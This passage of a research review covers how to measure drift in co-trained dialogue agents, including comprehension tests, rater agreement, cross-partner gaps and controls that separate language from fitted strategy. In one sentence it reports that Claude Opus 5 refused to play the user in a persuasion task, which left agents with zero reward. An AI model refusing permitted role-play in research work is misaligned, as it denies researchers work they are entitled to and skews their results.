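Testoni and Bernardi conclude that the second questioner's language had not drifted, but the figures support a weaker claim. If we treat the two sets of dialogues as independent samples, the second questioner could have been anywhere from about 6 points worse to 16 points better. The study also has no human-written dialogues for comparison, so we don't know how well people could have done on these photographs. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with the questioner's language, because the answerer gets about a fifth of its answers wrong. If those errors are independent, about two thirds of five-question dialogues contain at least one false answer.

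The grammar ratings did not distinguish the two questioners, because every dialogue got a perfect score. But on the full test set, the questioner trained on human dialogues repeated a question word for word in 36.8% of games, compared with about 22% for the other. These repeated questions waste turns even though they are grammatical.

Messages can also become more useful while getting much shorter. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained speakers with model listeners that estimate where a person would look while searching for the target. Human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%, and the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. People asked only about naturalness might well have preferred the longer descriptions.

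Both of these studies use picture games, so they don't show how far naturalness and success diverge in a negotiation.

### Reading a conversation and taking part in it

Testoni and Bernardi's readers saw finished dialogues and could not ask questions. Psychologists call someone in this position an overhearer, and the person being spoken to an addressee. In 1989, Schober and Clark compared the two in a card-matching task, in which one person describes pictures so that another can identify them. Overhearers heard every word, but only addressees could reply.

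*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Addressees matched the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. A third group, who started listening only in the third round, got 68% to 73% right, even though they could pause the recording.

A speaker and an addressee keep talking until the addressee has understood, then move on. An overhearer may need a different description or more time but can't get either. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on how dialogue models handle clarification, describes addressees as building understanding with the speaker and overhearers as passively consuming the result.

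The late overhearers had missed the rounds in which partners settled on short labels like "martini". Raters who see only the middle of a conversation lack the same context, so a researcher relying on their ratings could mistake ordinary human shorthand for drift.

Giving some readers the whole conversation and others only the end can show whether the pair agreed on a short label during the conversation, as people do, or during training. If the earlier turns make the label clear, the pair agreed on it during the conversation. If readers who have seen every turn still can't interpret it, the agreement probably dates from training. For example, earlier dialogue would not explain "Mike has a hat" if the pair had settled its meaning thousands of games before.

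Readers also need to see what the conversation is about. In the figure-describing experiment in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) varied how much the second partner had seen and heard of the first conversation. The second partner spent that conversation in one of four places, with eight groups for each place. The table shows how the speaker and the second partner did in their first round together.

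| Second partner during the first conversation | Time for the round | Speaker's words per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the speaker, with a view of the figures | 70 s | 15 |
| Watched and listened from the next room | 128 s | 23 |
| Listened in the same room but couldn't see the figures | 217 s | 46 |
| Was absent | 196 s | 30 |

The partners who had heard everything without seeing the figures were no faster than those who had been absent (the 21-second difference is not significant). Raters who read a transcript without the pictures could be in much the same position.

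The partners in the next room had seen and heard as much as those beside the speaker, but took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers were less certain that these partners had followed the conversation, so they explained more. A co-trained agent may not adjust like this, so a person may benefit less from taking part in a conversation with the agent than in one with another human.

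When a dialogue is a single message with no chance to reply, as in the picture game, a rater reading the message does the same task as a partner receiving it. In longer dialogues, ratings can understate how well people would understand as partners, because raters can't ask for clarification. Ratings can also overstate it if the partner's next turn reveals the meaning, so raters should see everything up to and including the message they are rating, but nothing after it.

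### Faults that a single reply conceals

Raters often judge a single reply to a few lines of fixed conversation, which is called a static rating. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) compared static ratings with interactive ratings, which people gave after chatting with a bot for at least three turns.

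One bot trained on film scripts replied "i'm sorry" when told "you're weird", which is a reasonable reply on its own. But when a person in a live chat said they felt sad, the bot answered "no". When the person insisted, it apologised twice and said it didn't want to know, then answered the next remark with another apology. A rater who saw only the first reply would not know that the bot kept using the same phrase.

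The researchers tested 12 bots, half of them trained with an extra objective meant to help them track emotion and meaning. Across 565 interactive ratings, the objective clearly improved the scores people gave (*p* = 0.003). The static comparisons also favoured it but were much noisier. In one of them, raters preferred the bot with the objective 36.9% of the time and the bot without it 36.6%. Comparing the two methods this way is not entirely fair, because only the interactive result pools all 12 bots. The stronger argument for live chat is that some faults, like constant apologising, can't show up in one reply.

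Fluency was a poor guide to quality even after a live chat. All 12 bots scored higher for fluency (about 4.0 on average) than for quality (about 2.5). Two of the bots trained on film scripts differed in fluency (3.9 and 2.7) but scored almost the same for quality (2.2 and 2.1).

A co-trained agent's training partner understands the agent's odd phrases, so transcripts of their conversations never show what the agent does when someone is confused. Raters should also read conversations that the agent had with people or with a held-out simulator.

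### When readers disagree

Researchers often report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' static comparisons, the median was 0.176 for bots trained on film scripts and 0.120 for bots trained on Reddit conversations. Raters could choose either reply or call a tie. If they used all three options equally often, these values would mean that two raters agreed about 45% and 41% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers suspect that very short contexts and placeholders for unknown words left too much open to interpretation.

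Disagreement among raters on a comprehension item can be a finding, whereas disagreement about which reply is better is mostly noise. If ten readers are asked which of two pictures a message describes and all choose the wrong one, the message has a clear ordinary meaning that differs from what the speaker intended. If five choose each picture, the message doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers sometimes remove items on which raters are split, but here that would remove the messages most likely to show pragmatic drift.

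This analysis requires several readers per message. Testoni and Bernardi had only one reader per dialogue, so their data can't show whether readers failed in the same way.

### Can a language model replace the human reader?

A language model could answer thousands of comprehension items for little money. But it can underestimate human understanding as well as overestimate it.

Wang, Li and colleagues found signs of underestimation when they tested seven models that take both images and text. The models read transcripts of ten pairs of people matching pictures of dogs or baskets, then had to identify the ten targets, in order, among 13 pictures. The larger commercial models' average accuracy ranged from 45.8% to 76.5% across models and rounds, while the open-weight models never exceeded 42.8%. The people in the recordings got every picture right, but they were taking part in the conversations.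 Schober and Clark's overhearers, who got 80% to 90% right, are a fairer comparison, although they heard different conversations about different pictures.

Unlike those overhearers, the models did not improve consistently over the rounds. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Testing human overhearers and current models on the same transcripts would show whether they do.

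Comparisons of human and model comprehension also depend on how people are allowed to read. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) argues that an earlier study overestimated people's comprehension and underestimated the models'. Its experiment compared people who could reread a sentence with people whose rereading was restricted. The researchers consider restricted rereading more natural. Tests of a dialogue agent should match the conditions of ordinary use, in which people may skim long messages.

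The same study found that GPT-4o's grammar judgements could match those of either untrained people or experts, depending on the prompt. The naturalness ratings a model gives therefore depend partly on whom the researcher asked it to imitate.

Overestimation is the greater danger for co-trained agents. Many language models learn from much the same web text, and some also learn from text written by other models. A model reader may therefore share habits the agent learned in pretraining and understand messages that people can't, much as the retrieval model picked the right frame from captions that people could hardly use. A more capable reader may make the problem worse by picking up faint cues that people miss.

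Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried a different substitute for human raters, a formula fitted to predict human ratings from features such as sentiment and similarity between turns. They applied it to conversations that each bot held with itself, which they call self-play even though the bots learn nothing from them. Across the bots, the predictions correlated above 0.7 with people's quality ratings. This would be a poor test for an agent trained with its own copy, because the copy has already learned the pair's conventions. The researchers suggest using an outside model or a fixed copy if anyone trains an agent to raise this score.

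A developer can check a model reader by giving it and a group of people the same items, with messages from before and after co-training. Suppose the model scores 82% before and 88% after, while people score 80% and 71%. The model's overestimate has grown from 2 points to 17, and a developer who relied on the model would see an improvement even though people's scores had fallen. A constant overestimate would do less harm, because it would cancel out when the developer compared the two versions. Because the overestimate can change with training, people should answer a sample of the items for each new version of the agent.

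## How large are the drops, and how much of them is due to language?

Published drops range from nothing to almost the whole score. Hanabi agents trained by self-play scored about 24 points with their own partner and 2.5 with agents from other runs, while one speaker in the picture game did slightly better with people than with its own listener. Comparing these drops requires summarizing them in the same way. It also requires separating out the part due to language, because a new partner can lower a score for unrelated reasons.

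### Two ways to summarise a drop

The cross-partner gap takes two scores from the trained agent, one with its training partner and one with a new partner. The share of gain retained also takes the untrained agent's scores. Suppose training raises the score from *M*₀ to *M*₁ with the training partner and from *N*₀ to *N*₁ with the new one. Then

gap = *M*₁ − *N*₁

share of gain retained = (*N*₁ − *N*₀) / (*M*₁ − *M*₀).

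A share of 100% means that the agent improved as much with the new partner as with the old one. A share of 0% means that it did not improve with the new partner, and a negative share means that training made it worse with that partner.

In the table, arrows run from the score before reward training to the score after it. A single number means the study did not report the earlier score. Gaps are in each study's own units.

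| Study and measure | Training partner | New partner | With training partner | With new partner | Gap | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, cooperative game, points | Co-trained | People | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Liao and colleagues, semi-competitive game, points | Co-trained | People | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 0.9 | 76% |
| Lazaridou and colleagues, fine-tuning without KL penalty, % right | Co-trained | People | 77 → 82 | 78 → 62 | 20 | −320% |
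| Lazaridou and colleagues, noisy-channel reranker, % right | Co-trained | People | 77 → 83 | 78 → 86 | −3 | 133% |
| Jacob and colleagues, joint training, % won | Co-trained | Imitation-only instructor | 30.3 → 65.7 | 30.3 → 48.4 | 17.3 | 51% |
| Jacob and colleagues, three times as long, % won | Co-trained | Imitation-only instructor | 30.3 → 86.9 | 30.3 → 59.2 | 27.7 | 51% |
| Hu and colleagues, Hanabi self-play, points | Co-trained | Agents from other runs | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 | – |
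| Wang, Cai and colleagues, larger pair, second agent, % agreed | Co-trained | GLM-5.2 | 97.4 | 92.9 | 4.5 | – |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, smaller pair, first agent, % agreed | Co-trained | GLM-5.2 | 51.7 | 65.7 | −14.0 | – |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, trained against Qwen, % agreed | Fixed | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7 | 59.6 | 30.1 | – |
| Suh and colleagues, trained with basic role-player, judge score | Fixed | Fine-tuned simulator | 68.5 → 88.5 | 60.9 → 72.9 | 15.6 | 60% |
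| Suh and colleagues, trained with fine-tuned simulator, judge score | Fixed | Basic role-player | 60.9 → 82.5 | 68.5 → 88.7 | −6.2 | 94% |
| Lewis and colleagues, negotiation, % agreed | Fixed | People | 87.9 → 94.4 | 76.5 → 57.2 | 37.2 | −297% |

### When the two summaries disagree

GPT-3.5's cooperative training carried over to people better than its semi-competitive training when judged by the gap (0.5 points lost, compared with 0.9), but worse when judged by the share (61%, compared with 76%). The share was lower mostly because people helped the untrained model in the cooperative game, so it started at 4.6 points with them and had less left to gain. Even if the trained model had scored 12.1 with people, matching its score with a copy of itself, the share would have been only 66%, close to the actual 61%. The same calculation gives 93% for the semi-competitive game.

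In the strategy game MiniRTS, the gap and the share disagree in a different way. Tripling the length of joint training widened the gap from 17.3 to 27.7 points but left the share at 51%. The executor improved with outside instructors too, winning about 11 points more with the imitation-only instructor and with each of three instructors trained under other rules. The gap widened because the executor improved twice as fast with its own instructor, not because it became harder for outsiders to use.

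Shares become unreliable when the matched gain is small. In the picture game, fine-tuning without a KL penalty raised the joint score by 5 points over the captioner and lowered the human score by 16, a share of −320%. With the penalty, the changes were +2 and −9, a share of −450%. By this measure the penalty looks harmful, although people understood the penalised speaker better (69% against 62%) and its gap was half as large.

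The −320% is also very imprecise. If the joint scores come from all 1,000 difficult pairs in the test set, the 5-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. With that uncertainty alone, the share could be anywhere from about −190% to below −1,000%. It is clearer to report that the score rose by 5 points with the joint listener and fell by 16 points with people.

In the study by Suh and colleagues, an assistant trained with the basic role-player kept 60% of its gain in judges' scores when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, but people showed no preference for the trained assistant. People gave preferences rather than scores out of 100, so we can't compute what share of the gain remained with them.

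The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one in 68.4% of comparisons when language models judged replies to recorded conversations, and in 58.1% when people chose during live writing tasks. Its advantage over an even split was less than half as large with people, but this comparison is rough because the tasks differed as well as the judges.

### Why there is no typical drop

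An average of the last column of the table would be meaningless, partly because the tasks have different baselines. Guessing gives 50% in the two-picture game, so the fine-tuned speaker lost 20 of its 32 points above chance when it fell from 82% to 62%. The speaker that invented its own code fell 48 points, from 98% to chance. In a negotiation, the same fall would still leave the agent reaching a deal half the time.

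Easy test items can also hide a drop. In the picture game, people given a randomly chosen human caption found the target 92% of the time on easy pairs and 81% on difficult ones. When the two pictures look different, almost any true description works, so a speaker with private conventions could do well on easy pairs through the literal meaning of its words alone.

The share also depends on when researchers stop training and which outcome they measure, so two different figures for the same task can both be correct. The 61% for cooperative negotiation uses the best score that any version of the model reached. After the full ten rounds, the agreement rate had risen by 84.2 points between copies of the model and by 31.3 points with people, which is 37% as much.

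An average over several tasks can hide a drop in one of them. Phan and colleagues trained an agent against GPT-5.5 playing the user and tested it with GPT-5.6. The agent's average score over eight sets of tasks rose from 19.4 before training to 26.9, but its score for persuading the user fell from 57.5 to 45.2, even though it had trained on persuasion tasks.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems because the tasks, the scale and the new partner stay the same, but the size of a drop still doesn't show what caused it.

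### What a gap can and cannot reveal

Wang, Cai and colleagues derive a formula that shows why. Take all the conversations that the agent has with its training partner. Let *R* be the agent's reward for a conversation, and let *w* be the probability of that conversation with a new partner divided by its probability with the training partner. If there are several new partners, *w* is the average over them. Then

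gap = Cov(*R*, 1 − *w*),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The formula requires that any conversation the new partner could have is at least possible with the training partner.

Suppose a successful conversation earns 1 point and a failed one earns 0, and that 90% of conversations succeed with the training partner but 60% with a new partner. If the probabilities of all successful conversations change by one factor and those of all failed conversations by another, *w* is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for a success and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a failure. The covariance has a magnitude of 0.3, which equals the gap in average score (0.9 − 0.6).

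The gap is positive when the highest-reward conversations are ones that new partners seldom have. The formula gives the same result whether this happens because the new partner misunderstood the agent, understood and refused, or lacked the skill to follow through.

### Four causes of a lower score

The picture game offers the clearest case of a drop caused by language. People scored 78% with the captioner, so they could do the task, and there was nothing to bargain over. The fixed listener, which can't lose patience or skim, scored 63% with the speaker fine-tuned without a penalty, almost the same as people's 62%. Nearly all of the 16-point loss therefore seems to come from the messages. (People judged the captioner and the fine-tuned speakers in separate sessions, which could account for a little of it.)

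Much of that loss came from broken grammar rather than private meaning. The experiment with human-written captions ruled out bad grammar, so it gives a better idea of how large a loss private meaning can cause. In that experiment, the joint listener went from 4 points below people to 8 points above them.

An agent can communicate well with a new partner and still earn a lower reward because its strategy was fitted to its training partner. The second agent in the larger negotiating pair closed nearly as many deals with GLM-5.2 as with its training partner, but the value of the items it got in those deals fell from 81% to 67% of the value of all the items. With failed negotiations counted as zero, its average fell from 79% to 63%. The most likely explanation is that its training partner had learned to concede more than GLM-5.2 would, although a misread offer can also lead to a poor deal.

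The agreement rate understates the loss even more for the agent trained against fixed Qwen. When it met DeepSeek V4 Pro, its agreement rate fell by a third, and the value of its items in completed deals fell from 76% to 32%. Its average result fell from 68% to 19%.

A new partner may be less capable or less willing. Claude Opus 5, one of the user models Phan and colleagues used for testing, refused to play the user in the persuasion task, so agents received zero reward. Phan and colleagues warn that these zeros don't measure the agents' ability.

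People also make slips, such as entering the wrong numbers after agreeing on a deal. These errors are partly under the agent's control, since shorter messages might have prevented some of them in the cooperative negotiations. Researchers should count these errors when testing whether people can use the agent, but record them separately when testing whether it has a private convention.

### How much of the MiniRTS drop could be language?

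The imitation-only instructor plans worse than the joint executor's own instructor, and bad plans alone could explain drops of 17.3 and 27.7 points. Under one set of modified rules, the same multitask executor won 88.3% of games with an instructor trained for those rules and only 41% with an instructor trained for different ones. The two instructors may also have used the orders slightly differently, but most of that 47-point difference presumably came from the second instructor choosing the wrong units to build.

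The multitask executor can serve as a yardstick for the instructor's weakness. When the imitation-only instructor took over, the multitask executor lost 15.8 points with standard training and 23.4 with longer training. If the weaker plans cost both executors the same amount, what remains for the joint executor is:

- 17.3 − 15.8 = 1.5 points with standard training;
- 27.7 − 23.4 = 4.3 points with longer training;
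- 27.7 − 15.8 = 11.9 points when the joint executor has longer training and the multitask executor has standard training.

Jacob and colleagues computed each win rate from 2,000 games, so these differences have 95% margins of about 4 points. The first difference could easily be due to chance. The second barely exceeds its margin, and the third compares executors with different amounts of practice. The margins also don't include variation between training runs, which could be larger.

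The estimates could be too low, because the multitask executor had drifted too, and the baseline includes its misreadings. They could be too high if joint training had produced a better planner than multitask training did, because the joint executor would then have lost more good advice in the swap. The evidence is consistent with changed meanings accounting for between a few and a dozen points of the longer-trained joint executor's drop of almost 28. Measuring the effect directly would require a control that changes the wording but not the plan.

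### Subtracting what the untrained agent loses

The simplest control is to test the untrained agent with the same new partner. If it loses as much as the trained agent does, training didn't cause the loss. Researchers can subtract one gap from the other to get a difference of differences:

*D* = (*M*₁ − *N*₁) − (*M*₀ − *N*₀).

For the assistant trained with the basic role-player, *D* is 15.6 − 7.6 = 8.0 points. This excludes the part of the gap that is due to the fine-tuned simulator being harder to satisfy. *D* also equals the matched gain multiplied by one minus the share retained (here 20.0 × 0.4), so *D* and the share retained contain the same information about what training added.

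The subtraction assumes that changing partners affects the trained and untrained agents equally. This assumption fails when people compensate for a weak agent's mistakes. In the cooperative negotiations, the untrained model scored 3.9 points higher with people than with a copy. *D* is therefore 4.4 points, even though the trained model scored only 0.5 points lower with people. Before training, 22% of cooperative games between copies ended because the model made five formatting errors in a row. People could also steer the model around some of its other mistakes. Once the model stopped making them, people's help raised its score less, and this reduction is included in *D* as a loss.

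The assumption also fails when the partner refuses to play. If the trained and untrained agents both score zero because of a refusal, *D* equals the whole matched gain, as if the agent had lost everything it learned. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately and exclude them from the scores.

*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, corrects for weak partners by dividing the agent's score by the score of an agent trained specifically to do well with the same partner. This measure, best response proximity, is 80% if the specialist scores 60 with a weak partner and the tested agent scores 48. In MiniRTS, the longer-trained multitask executor won 67.2% of games with the imitation-only instructor, so an executor trained specifically for that instructor should win at least as many. The longer-trained joint executor won 59.2%, which is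 then at most 88% of the win rate attainable with that instructor.

Few projects could train a specialist with people, since it might take thousands of games. A practical substitute is the score of an experienced human partner on the same tasks. However, neither correction separates language from strategy, because fitted language and fitted strategy both appear only after training.

### Changing the wording and keeping the plan

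Researchers can test whether language contributes to the drop by translating the agent's messages into plain wording before the new partner reads them. They first build a glossary from the training partner's responses. If that partner goes to the back entrance whenever the agent writes "front desk", the translator writes "back entrance". Unlike a paraphrase test, which keeps a message's ordinary meaning, this translation restores the meaning the pair had given it. If the new partner then does better, the original wording contributed to the drop.

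Sometimes the glossary needs only one rule. For the GPT-3.5 negotiators that listed their partner's share instead of their own, a program could correct each proposal by subtracting it from the full set of items. If most games with people then ended in agreement, the inverted proposals would explain most of the failures. Liao and colleagues don't report trying this.

When the listener has drifted, the speaker's ordinary wording has to be translated into the wording the listener now responds to. For the joint MiniRTS executor, researchers could find the order that most reliably makes it build a swordman and substitute that order whenever the imitation-only instructor writes "build swordman". The instructor's plans would be no better than before, so any increase in wins would come from the changed wording.

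The translator should see only the message and the glossary. If it can also see the target picture or the agent's private values, it may add information the agent never sent. The same translator should process the untrained agent's messages, because tidier English could help any agent.

A glossary doesn't address problems such as vagueness, odd emphasis and excessive length. In a stricter control, the researchers record what the agent intends, such as the division of items it is offering, and a person puts it into words for the new partner. The plan stays the same, so a higher score must come from how the person communicated it. Here too, a person should word the untrained agent's plans for comparison.

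This works only when a plan exists separately from the message, as a negotiator's offer or a dispatcher's route does. In the picture game, deciding what to mention is most of the task, so a person who rewrote the message freely would be doing the speaker's job.

### An invented example with all the controls

The following numbers are invented. A company co-trains two models, one that plans deliveries and another that plays the driver. The planner tells the driver by message which parcels to leave where. The score is the percentage of routes completed correctly. The company tests the planner with human drivers before and after co-training.

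| Condition | Untrained planner | Trained planner | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| People | 46 | 60 | 14 |
| People, messages translated with a glossary | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| People, same plans worded by a person | 49 | 76 | 27 |
| People, same plans worded by a person, with a check for slips | 51 | 80 | 29 |

The trained planner scores 90 with the simulator and 60 with people, a cross-partner gap of 30 points. Training raised its score by 40 points with the simulator and 14 with people, so the share of gain retained is 14/40, or 35%. The untrained planner already scored 4 points lower with people, so the difference of differences is 30 − 4 = 26 points.

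Translation raises the trained planner's score by 12 points and the untrained planner's by 2, so about 10 points of the loss come from private meanings like "front desk". Having a person word the plans adds another 3 points to the improvement. Those points are also due to language, but they were lost to vague or overlong messages rather than to words with changed meanings. Having drivers confirm each parcel before leaving it recovers 2 more points that training had lost to slips.

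That leaves 40 − 29 = 11 points. The drivers now have clear instructions and a chance to correct their slips, but the trained planner still does worse with them than it did with its simulated partner. The most likely cause is that the planner's strategy is fitted to that partner. For instance, the simulated driver was never held up in traffic, so the planner may have learned to pack too many stops into each route.

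| Source of the 30-point gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Present before training | 4 |
| Private meanings | 10 |
| Other problems with wording | 3 |
| Slips | 2 |
| Remainder, probably fitted strategy | 11 |

Language accounts for 13 of the 30 points here, so a company that blamed the whole gap on it might spend months rewriting messages without fixing a planner that overloads its drivers.

Small samples would make this breakdown imprecise. With 500 independent routes in each human condition, the 10-point estimate for private meanings has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points, and the 3-point and 2-point estimates can't be distinguished from zero. Using the same routes and drivers in every condition would narrow the margins.

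The order of the steps can also change the result. If the company had introduced the parcel check first, drivers confused by "front desk" might have asked where to go, and some of the drop caused by private meanings would have been attributed to slips.
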